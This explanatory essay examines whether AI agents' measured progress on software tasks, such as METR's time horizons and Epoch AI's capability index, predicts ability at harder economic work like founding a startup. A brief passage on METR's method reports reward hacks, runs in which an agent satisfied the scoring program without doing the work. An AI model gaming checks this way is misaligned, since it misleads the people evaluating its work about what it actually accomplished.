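# Do AI gains on software tasks carry over to economically valuable work with more context and more complex environments?

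## What do software task measurements show, and what is in question?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to complete a task over many steps. In early 2023, the best models could handle programming jobs that take a person a few minutes. By 2026, agents were finishing some jobs that take a skilled programmer a day or two. It is much less clear whether these gains carry over to work such as winning a young firm's first customers or running the firm afterwards, and the answer matters a good deal for forecasting AI's economic effects. People who do that work rely on knowledge they have picked up over months, they work among other people, and their results come slowly and are hard to interpret. The running example will be founding a startup, which has all of these features.

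A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them, which lets researchers compare models. The environment is everything the agent acts on and gets responses from. In a programming task, that is a code repository and the machine that runs the code; for a founder, it is customers, employees, rivals and a market. A checkable task is one whose success a computer can test quickly, for example by running a set of tests on a piece of code. Context is what a worker must already know to do the task well, beyond what the instructions say. For example, an engineer with three years on a payments system knows not to change an odd-looking function because a bank depends on it, and a founder knows which of last month's enthusiastic prospects were only being polite.

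The claim that AI is better at software than at business can mean that AI is worse at business today (a level gap) or that it is improving more slowly at business (a rate gap). A level gap alone amounts to a delay, but a rate gap makes software a worse guide to business every year. Suppose an agent can do software tasks of up to 16 hours and sales tasks of up to one hour, a level gap of four doublings. If both lengths double every four months, the agent reaches today's software level in sales after 16 months, and software tasks remain 16 times as long as sales tasks. If the sales length doubles only every eight months, the agent takes 32 months to reach that level, and halfway through, software tasks are already 64 times as long.

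### How METR turns test results into hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the idea of measuring an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It was published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's researchers wanted to explain why models could not reliably do fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance, even though their capabilities were rising fast. They suggested that agents often have the skills for each single step but fail to string many steps together. If so, the length of a task should predict whether an agent succeeds at it, and it did on METR's software and reasoning tasks.

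To measure how long tasks take people, METR contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful completion times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For example, successful times of one, two and four hours give a length of two hours. Each task typically gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's value instead.

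METR then combines the model with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its interaction with them, and makes six independent runs at each task. A scoring program marks each run a success or a failure. METR's staff also look for reward hacks, runs in which the agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the work, and rescore them. The agent's speed doesn't affect the result. When an agent succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the human.

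Each agent now has a record of successes and failures on tasks of known length. METR fits a logistic curve to that record, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks down to near-certain failure on very long ones:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *b* is the slope and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero, so *p* is one half. Because the logarithm has base 2, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by *e* to the power *b*.

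If *b* is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is 40 hours, a working week, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. The agent then has a 65% chance on a 20-hour task and a 35% chance on an 80-hour one. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so at the 80% horizon *b*(log₂*h* − log₂*t*) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, or a factor of about 5, so the 80% horizon is one fifth of the 50% horizon, about eight hours. The same arithmetic gives a little over three hours at 90% reliability and about 12 minutes at 99%.

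That last figure is an unreliable extrapolation. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially. But the example shows how much a reported horizon depends on the chosen reliability level. It also shows that the ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope, *b*. If the slope stays roughly the same from model to model, the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same pace, and METR finds that their trends are very similar.

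A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's older task suite, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Task length is measured in human working time, which is closer to what a new hire or a freelancer would need than to what an experienced employee would need on a familiar project.

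### The software trend

METR first estimated in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it re-estimated the trend with a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
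| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

How fast this is depends on where one starts counting. Over the whole period since 2019 the doubling time is still 196 days. Counting from 2023 it is 131 days, and from 2024 it is 89. Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks: on the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR changed the tasks and the testing software, with no change to the model. (METR corrected a further statistical mistake in March 2026, so the table's values are not its final ones.)

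At the start of 2026, the long-run trend pointed to a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, a METR staff member recalled in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. That soon looked too cautious, as METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. However, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*), and David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

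The noise arises because, to estimate the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it posted a notice the same day that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the old suite could not distinguish a model with a horizon of 20 hours from one with a horizon of 60.

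*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November 2026, reports how publicly available models perform on abilities relevant to AI research. Its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. The *MIT Technology Review* coverage gives the doubling time on the earlier plot as four months, which is closer to METR's figure of 131 days since 2023 than to the original seven months.

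Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models of late 2026. Naam cites this estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to dispute its relevance to real work. It is weaker evidence than a METR measurement because Todd inferred it from Anthropic's internal index of general capability, whose scores tend to rise with time horizons. Nobody had directly measured agents' success on tasks of that length. If the estimate is a 50% horizon, its upper end is the working week in the example above, which corresponds to an 80% horizon of one working day.

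### How firm the numbers are

Several outsiders have reanalyzed METR's data, with different implications for how fast time horizons are growing and how long they are. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human task times, which METR treats as exact even though each rests on a few attempts or, for some tasks, an estimate. METR had human baseline times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January suite. Accounting for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

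This is about what one would expect, since an error that stretches every task by the same factor also stretches every horizon by that factor and doesn't affect the doubling time. But the published doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task length. That could have happened if METR's more able contractors tended to get the harder tasks, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they would be for a typical professional. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for more.

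Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, questioned a different assumption in METR's formula, that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They estimated the shape of that relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found it close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks of 3 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the increase from GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, to OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, at about 40 minutes, falls within that flat range.

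Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result makes it harder to treat each doubling as a fixed gain in ability. It is also a reason for caution about tasks that take weeks or months, because no one yet knows the shape of the relation at those lengths.

### Why software, and what it leaves open

Software became the best-measured domain largely because it is easy to test. A test needs only a computer with the right files, which anyone can copy and reset, and a program can score the results. METR estimates that the thousand or so runs of a full evaluation could in theory finish in about a day, but in practice they take a week or two because infrastructure breaks and runs must be checked for reward hacks. Evaluators cannot test how well an AI runs a startup this quickly, or reset real customers between attempts.

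Financial incentives and research priorities also favor a focus on software. Programmers are expensive and AI companies employ many of them, so a company that automates coding can sell the product and use it to build its next model. METR measures software tasks partly because it wants to know how soon AI might speed up AI research.

The properties that make software easy to measure also make it easy to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards behaviour that scores well, which works best when scoring is automatic. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found a recent acceleration on three measures that focus heavily on programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Software could therefore have the best data of any domain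 but also be an unusually favourable case.

METR's researchers acknowledge that their tasks differ from ordinary work. *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, quotes their list of differences: automatic scoring leaves less room for open-ended solutions and value judgements, no task involves coordinating or competing with other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because a test can leave out much of a job and still track an ability the job requires. METR is more moderate. It denies that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate all jobs, and it expects horizons to span several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

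People disagree mostly about what the rising curve measures. METR's researchers initially suggested that it mainly measures the ability to keep a long chain of steps on course. If so, progress on software should show up in other work, perhaps after a delay, because a founder needs that ability as much as a programmer does. The curve may instead mainly measure skill at tasks that developers can score and therefore train on. In that case, an agent's time horizon could grow from a day to a month while the agent got little better at finding out what customers will pay for.

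## Why might founding a startup be harder for AI than writing software?

Founding a startup could be hard for AI because it requires a lot of context or because its environment is complex. A job can have one of these difficulties without the other. For example, an engineer who maintains a large product needs years of context but can test a change in minutes. The table compares that job with fixing a bug that someone has already described and with taking a software company from an idea to its first hundred paying customers.

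| Feature | Fixing a specified bug | Maintaining a large product one knows well | From an idea to a hundred paying customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written context | The bug report and the code | Code, documents, years of old discussions | Almost none inside the firm, plenty in public about markets and rivals |
| Unwritten context | Little | Why odd parts of the code exist | A sense of which problems people would pay to solve |
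| Knowledge of particular people | None | Colleagues and a few large customers | Prospects, first employees, investors |
| Memory built up over months | None | Essential from the start | None at first, more with every sales call |
| What the worker can observe | Every relevant file | The code, but less of how customers use it | Little of what customers think or rivals plan |
| Change during the work | None | Gradual | Possible in any week |
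| People who respond | None | Colleagues and users | Customers who bargain, rivals who copy |
| Feedback | Seconds, reliable | Minutes from tests, weeks from users | Weeks or months, noisy |
| Irreversible acts | Almost none | A few, such as losing customers' data | Many, such as spending the money or signing a contract |
| Goal | Given | Mostly given | The founder chooses the product, the buyer and the price |

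Maintenance needs the most accumulated context of the three, because the product and its history already exist. The startup starts with almost no internal history but has the hardest environment. If AI struggles with both, the reasons may differ.

### Knowledge that the instructions leave out

Written context is the easiest kind to supply, since an agent can read it. Unwritten context is harder to supply, and some of it may be impossible to write down. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gave the example of a cyclist who keeps his balance without being able to explain how. He thought medical diagnosis worked the same way, because textbooks list the symptoms but a student has to learn to recognise them at the bedside. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A founder's feeling that an enthusiastic potential customer will never buy is probably this kind of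 knowledge.

A machine might still be able to acquire tacit knowledge. Polanyi's claim was about what people can put into words, and his medical students did learn by practising under a teacher. Neural networks also learn from examples, and they recognise faces without anyone listing the features that distinguish them. The difficulty is getting enough examples. Hospitals hold large numbers of scans with known diagnoses, but few firms have recordings of sales meetings matched to what each customer did a year later.

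Other knowledge is easy to state but scattered among many people and soon out of date. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, called this knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by using the empty or half-filled journeys of tramp steamers. In arguing against central economic planning, Hayek pointed out that planners work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, even though those differences may matter for a particular decision. An AI founder that works only from reports and databases has the same problem, but much less so if it also joins calls and reads messages.

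Hayek also observed that prices convey a lot of local knowledge in condensed form. A manufacturer who uses tin needs to know that tin has become scarcer, but not why. Prices help an AI founder buy computing power or advertising, but they help less with a new kind of product, which has no market price yet.

Founders also need information from particular people, who have to be willing to share it. A purchasing manager might tell a founder over lunch that next year's budget is frozen, but never put it in an email. Whether she would tell an AI depends on trust and company rules as well as the AI's ability.

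### What makes an environment hard

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* classifies environments by features that make them easier or harder for any agent. These include whether the agent can observe everything relevant, whether there are other agents, whether the results of an action are predictable, and whether one decision affects later ones. The classification also covers whether the world changes while the agent is deciding what to do, whether states and actions are discrete or continuous, and whether the agent knows how actions lead to outcomes.

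Fixing a bug is relatively easy on most of these counts, while founding a startup is hard on almost all of them. When fixing a bug, the agent can read every file, the code doesn't change on its own, and the same command usually gives the same result. The task is still sequential, because early edits affect later ones, but METR's time horizons capture that difficulty fairly well.

Founding a startup might be harder partly because other agents respond to what the founder does. Russell and Norvig count something as another agent if its behaviour is best described as pursuing a goal that depends on what the first agent does. By this test, a rival who cuts prices in response to a launch is an agent, and so is a customer who delays signing in the hope of a discount, but a compiler is not. A founder's good plan may therefore stop working once others notice it.

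Irreversible acts are an extreme case of decisions that affect later ones. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of the code, but a founder cannot unsend a clumsy email to every prospect in a small industry. (METR includes irreversible mistakes in its measure of a task's "messiness".)

The classification assumes a performance measure, a standard for judging the agent. Alex's Notes' *Task Environments*, a reader's summary of a later edition, adds that the agent may not know this measure and may have to learn it, as a personal assistant learns its owner's preferences. A founder's problem is more open-ended than the assistant's, because the goal of making a profit gives little guidance on whom to serve first or when to abandon the idea, and the profit may not appear for years.

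None of this shows that AI can't do such work. Russell and Norvig's example of a hard environment is taxi driving, which is difficult in every respect except that the driver usually knows how the environment works. They described a fully automated taxi as somewhat beyond existing technology, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. However, taxi companies could collect data from millions of similar trips, and founders have no comparable data.

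### Slow and misleading feedback

A unit test, a small program that checks one piece of code, returns its result in seconds. Suppose instead that a founder wants to know which of two versions of a website turns more visitors into paying customers. A standard rule of thumb for the number of visitors that each version needs is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where *p* is the average conversion rate and *d* is the difference to detect. The factor of 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. To tell a 3% conversion rate from 2%, the founder needs 16 × 0.025 × 0.975 / 0.01² = 3,900 visitors per version. That is 7,800 visitors in all, or 78 days at 100 visitors a day. A ten-second set of software tests could run about 670,000 times in those 78 days.

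With 100 visitors a day and an average conversion rate of 2.5%, the firm would gain 2.5 customers a day and reach its hundredth after 40 days, when the test was only half finished. So the founder has to make this decision, and many others like it, on weaker evidence. Large differences show up quickly. Telling a 10% conversion rate from a 2% one takes about 280 visitors, or three days. Talking to one lost customer can also reveal a reason that no conversion rate would. But a conversation is harder to score than a unit test, and customers don't always know or admit why they didn't buy.

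The website test is noisy, but with enough visitors it gives the right answer. Some feedback misleads no matter how much of it there is. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting in which people learn something with the setting in which they apply it. It calls an environment kind if the two match apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. A larger sample might not help in a wicked environment. The website test is kind as long as later visitors resemble the earlier ones.

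Founders often lack a "kind" learning environment, meaning one where feedback is accurate and complete. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of failed entrepreneurs, who disappear from view, so people who study the survivors may overestimate the chance of success. They also describe a manager who drops a new process after a bad start and never finds out whether it would have worked. Similarly, a startup's first ten customers often get the founder's personal attention, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to how the next ninety will feel.

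A language model is trained on accounts of far more startups than any founder has read about, but this may not make up for slow feedback. If published accounts favour the survivors, training on more of them doesn't correct the bias. Human founders face the same distortions, and most have no experience of a previous startup to draw on. Wicked feedback makes founding hard for everyone, but it puts AI at a particular disadvantage only if AI needs more or cleaner feedback than people do to reach the same skill.

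Hogarth and colleagues suggest deliberately making environments kinder. In earlier experiments, people who experienced simulated outcomes one after another made quite accurate judgements on probability problems that people typically get wrong. AI developers could similarly build simulated markets. But the simulated customers would have to behave like real ones, or the mismatch between training and real markets would return.

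### Can a model that doesn't learn on the job do the job?

The best-known argument about context concerns memory built up over months. In a June essay, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements as they work. A language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it brings the same abilities to every session, and a user can do little to improve it except rewrite the instructions. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next.

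Patel's evidence was his own experience of spending perhaps a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast. He rated the models five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. A model could learn his taste from a paragraph he had rewritten, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. Summaries of earlier work didn't solve the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo a hard-won optimisation because the summary left out the reason for it. Patel expected summaries to work worse outside software, because software relies heavily on text. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn white-collar jobs as easily as a person.

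Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was a difference of degree. He said that people also learn by noticing what went well and adjusting, and that AI is worse at judging its own work and needs more examples, but is improving at both. He also thought that something other than learning on the job limited AI at most useful tasks, since agents at the time could not match software engineers who had three hours. That comparison is now out of date, because eight months later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. As agents get better at single tasks, a lack of memory is more likely to be what limits them.

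Since then, researchers have mostly left the model's parameters alone and given it an external memory. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this on simulated conversations with bank customers from the τ-bench benchmark. After each conversation, the agent wrote a short rule for its own later use. The success rate of Mistral Large, an open-weights model, rose to 1.6 times its baseline when the agent was told only whether it had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when it also saw the correct actions after a failure. With the same corrections, the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 25% to 40%.

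These are real gains from feedback that many firms already collect, but the test conditions favoured the agent. It attempted the same 97 tasks four times, so it could apply a correction to the task that produced it. The feedback was also never wrong. The researchers work for a company that develops memory systems.

Longer inputs have helped less than one might expect. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), the contents of a longer context window are still lost when the session ends, and models pay less reliable attention to long inputs. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory systems, describes evidence that letting stored memory grow without restriction makes agents worse because errors spread through it. Newer systems therefore try to extract what is worth keeping. For example, the system in *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional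 Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) turns recurring episodes into reusable skills.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is a harder test, with 120 professional tasks that each have five levels, the later ones building on earlier work. Agents keep their memory throughout but must pass each level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. Both figures understate how often it passed the levels it reached, because failing one level forfeits the rest. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would score about 46% and 24%. The results are therefore compatible with an agent that is fairly competent throughout but doesn't improve with experience. Feedback and a second attempt raised the typical system's score by only 5.3 percentage points.

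Patel's view had shifted slightly by December 2025, when he predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that progress would be gradual, with perhaps another five to ten years before AI learns continually at a human level. In a passage quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he argues that AI companies would have no reason to pay for special training in skills such as using a browser or Excel if models could soon learn on the job. I don't think that follows, because teaching a model a common skill once, before release, might save effort even if the model could learn well on the job. However, companies can't train a model in advance on what a particular startup's customers will say next month.

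### How far the replies go

People can write down much of the context AI needs, and AI gives them a reason to record more, but having the right documents isn't enough. Tablan and colleagues note that on the τ-bench banking tasks, leading models succeed about 25% of the time when they must search some 700 policy documents. When they receive the essential documents at the start, they still succeed only about 40% of the time, so most of the failures remain.

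AI also reads far faster than people. It could read a product's entire support history in an afternoon, while a new employee might need weeks. This gives AI a large advantage over a newcomer, but a smaller one over a colleague who remembers incidents that nobody recorded.

An AI can make many attempts at a coding task in parallel and use tests to pick the best one, but a startup has to try its ideas on real customers, who are scarcer. Testing ten versions of the website would take 39,000 visitors in total, or 390 days at 100 visitors a day. Parallel copies of a model could still interview many people at once or start separate firms in separate markets, and Patel himself expects that copies will eventually be able to pool what they learn. That would give them a considerable advantage over human founders, who mostly learn from one company at a time.

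The reply I find most persuasive is that a new firm has little internal history, so the AI isn't competing with a veteran employee who remembers past decisions. But it may well be competing with someone who has spent ten years in the industry and knows its buyers, and the firm starts building its own history with the first sales call.

### A level gap, a rate gap or neither

Missing context should mainly lower AI's performance compared with software tasks, rather than slow its improvement. A better model will still lack the missing facts, but it will ask better questions and make better use of the information it has, so performance can improve as quickly from a lower starting point. The performance gap should be wide for maintaining an old product and narrow in a startup's first weeks. A hard environment should also lower performance, because partial information and active rivals reduce success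 rates, but there is no clear reason it would slow improvement.

If Patel is right that employees learn on the job and models don't, a model will do worse relative to an employee over two years than over two weeks. Until memory improves, AI time horizons could keep doubling on tasks that suit a newcomer while AI gains much more slowly on experienced employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, doubts that this difference would last. In his reply to Patel, he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as humans do by the end of 2028, because he expects AI that can write software to speed up AI research.

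Slow feedback limits how much time AI can save a founder, because an agent that codes ten times as fast as a person doesn't find out what customers want ten times as fast. It isn't a reason to expect a gap in ability, since the 78-day test takes a human founder 78 days too. But it is a reason to expect a rate gap, because developers can collect thousands of scored attempts at a programming task for training in the time it takes to observe one startup. That gap may be smaller, or may not exist at all, if reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also improves the judgement a founder needs.

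If the replies about reading speed and the lack of history are right, neither gap should appear in a startup's early months, and AI may even have an advantage. Comparing new and old firms could help tell the explanations apart. If missing context is the main obstacle, agents should do better at starting small firms than at taking over work in old ones. If poor feedback is the main obstacle, they should do better in old firms, which have working tests and enough customers to finish an experiment in a day.

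## Do models that score higher on coding also score higher on other tests?

Models that score higher on coding generally score higher on other tests too. Epoch AI compared how models rank on 15 benchmarks, which it sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. It calculated the Spearman rank correlation for each pair of benchmarks, using at least five models that had scores on both. The correlation is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

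If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68, as between tests of different subjects, means that a model that beats another on one test also beats it on the other about 75% of the time. For tests of the same subject, where the correlation is 0.79, the figure is only slightly higher, at about 80%.

However, a correlation only measures whether scores move together, so it can't show a level gap or a rate gap. Suppose four successive models score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on coding tasks, and 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% on sales tasks. The correlation is perfect, but the sales scores are a tenth as high as the coding scores and have risen a tenth as fast.

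### A general factor

Principal component analysis is a way to find out how many separate dimensions a set of scores contains. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most of the differences between models, the second captures the most of what remains, and so on. If the benchmarks measured unrelated things, no component would capture much more than the others.

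In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half of the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar: 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), 0.28 for competition mathematics problems and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified (bugs from real software projects). A model that scores high on this component tends to do well on all the tests, so researchers call it a general factor.

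The second component has positive weights for office tasks, operating a desktop computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights for understanding video and the hardest mathematics problems. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI. But the component is only slightly larger than one would expect from random data. The analysis also estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than they are.

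Another group's paper, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), reports an even larger first factor, which accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. That share depends heavily on which models and benchmarks are included, so the difference between half and three quarters doesn't mean much.

A stricter test is to hide some of a model's scores and try to predict them from the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the possible scores available. They hid half of each model's scores and predicted them with a method that allows for two underlying factors. The median error was 4.6 percentage points. They then repeated this without any benchmarks from the same category as the target, so other coding tests, for example, couldn't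 help predict a coding score. The error did not change significantly. This is good evidence that coding scores carry much the same information as other scores.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Few models have taken all the same benchmarks, and old benchmarks stop distinguishing new models once they all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with both problems by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

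$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while one with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%.

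The index covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A statistical procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using overlaps between benchmarks to put the results on a common scale. If model A has taken tests 1 and 2 and model B has taken tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 make it possible to compare A's score on test 1 with B's on test 3. Each model needs at least four usable scores. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. According to Epoch AI, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched.

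The ECI formula gives each model only one capability number, so the index assumes a general factor and can't be evidence for one. The evidence is how well that number fits the model's test scores. Highly specialised models can get a low ECI despite being very good in their own field.

The size of a gain on the ECI also depends on the index's formula. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on measuring AI progress, points out that the formula's S-shaped curve determines how many points of capability separate a score of 27% from one of 88%. A different curve would keep the models in the same order but change the distances between them, so the essay concludes that the ECI is good for ranking models but can't show how much more capable one is than another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, warns that the method probably overestimates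 the difficulty of new, hard benchmarks on which most models score close to zero. Tests of messy professional work are often like this.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that its method scales the separate software and mathematics versions of the index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The trends therefore cannot show whether mathematics is improving faster than other domains, because the scaling removes any such difference. The scores can still show a model's relative strengths, since a model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 is better at mathematics than its other scores would suggest.

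### One ability or many

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so raising that ability improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve every ability.

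Training an AI system on one task has sometimes made it good at others, but not always. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict text from the web and outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

For an AI founder, the question is whether progress on coding also improves a model's judgement about customers, or whether that judgement improves only when a developer finds and pays for suitable training data, which is scarce.

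Benchmark scores hardly distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that scores on different benchmarks will rise together. The Claude component is slight evidence for many abilities, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI considers it stronger evidence that developers spend heavily on training tasks for particular industries, which they would have less reason to buy if coding practice improved everything. But developers might buy such tasks even if the benefits of coding practice did spread widely.

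A better test would be a benchmark of something unusual that no developer has trained for. If it still correlated with the general factor, that would be evidence that a single ability underlies the scores. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on. People also pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, so the unusual benchmarks that become well known aren't a fair sample.

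Another approach is to prepare all the models equally before testing them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes an experiment with GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems that initially ranked the models quite differently. After each model was briefly trained on the type of task in the test, the rankings agreed much more closely. Some of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore comes from differences in familiarity, which could hide a common ability. But agreement is much easier to get between two mathematics tests than between coding and sales. Training experiments, covered in a later section, address the question more directly.

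### How unrelated skills can correlate

Scores on two unrelated skills can be strongly correlated across models because newer models tend to score higher on both. Suppose coding and sales are unrelated, but developers improve both by 10 points a year. Models are released at a steady rate over three years, and each score differs from the trend by random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, independently for the two skills.

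Over the three years, the trend spreads the models evenly across a range of 30 points, which gives a variance of 30²/12 = 75. The noise adds 3² = 9 to the variance of each skill. Only the trend is common to both, so the correlation is

$$r = \frac{75}{75 + 9} \approx 0.89$$

The correlation is about 0.48 among models released within one year of each other, and zero among models with the same release date, where the trend contributes nothing. In a principal component analysis of all three years, the first component would explain 95% of the variance, even though the two skills have no ability in common. The correlation also doesn't measure the pace of progress. It would still be 0.89 if sales scores rose half as fast and had half as much noise.

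Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would score the later model higher. Fiction.liveBench, a reading test, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, grouped models by release date and analysed each group's scores on four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and coding. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later models, many of which reason at length before answering.

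We would expect this if release dates inflate the overall correlation, but the groups contain only eight, seven and four models. With four models, the first component must account for at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks are unrelated. Some of the decline may also come from saturation, because once the best models all score above 90%, the remaining differences are mostly noise.

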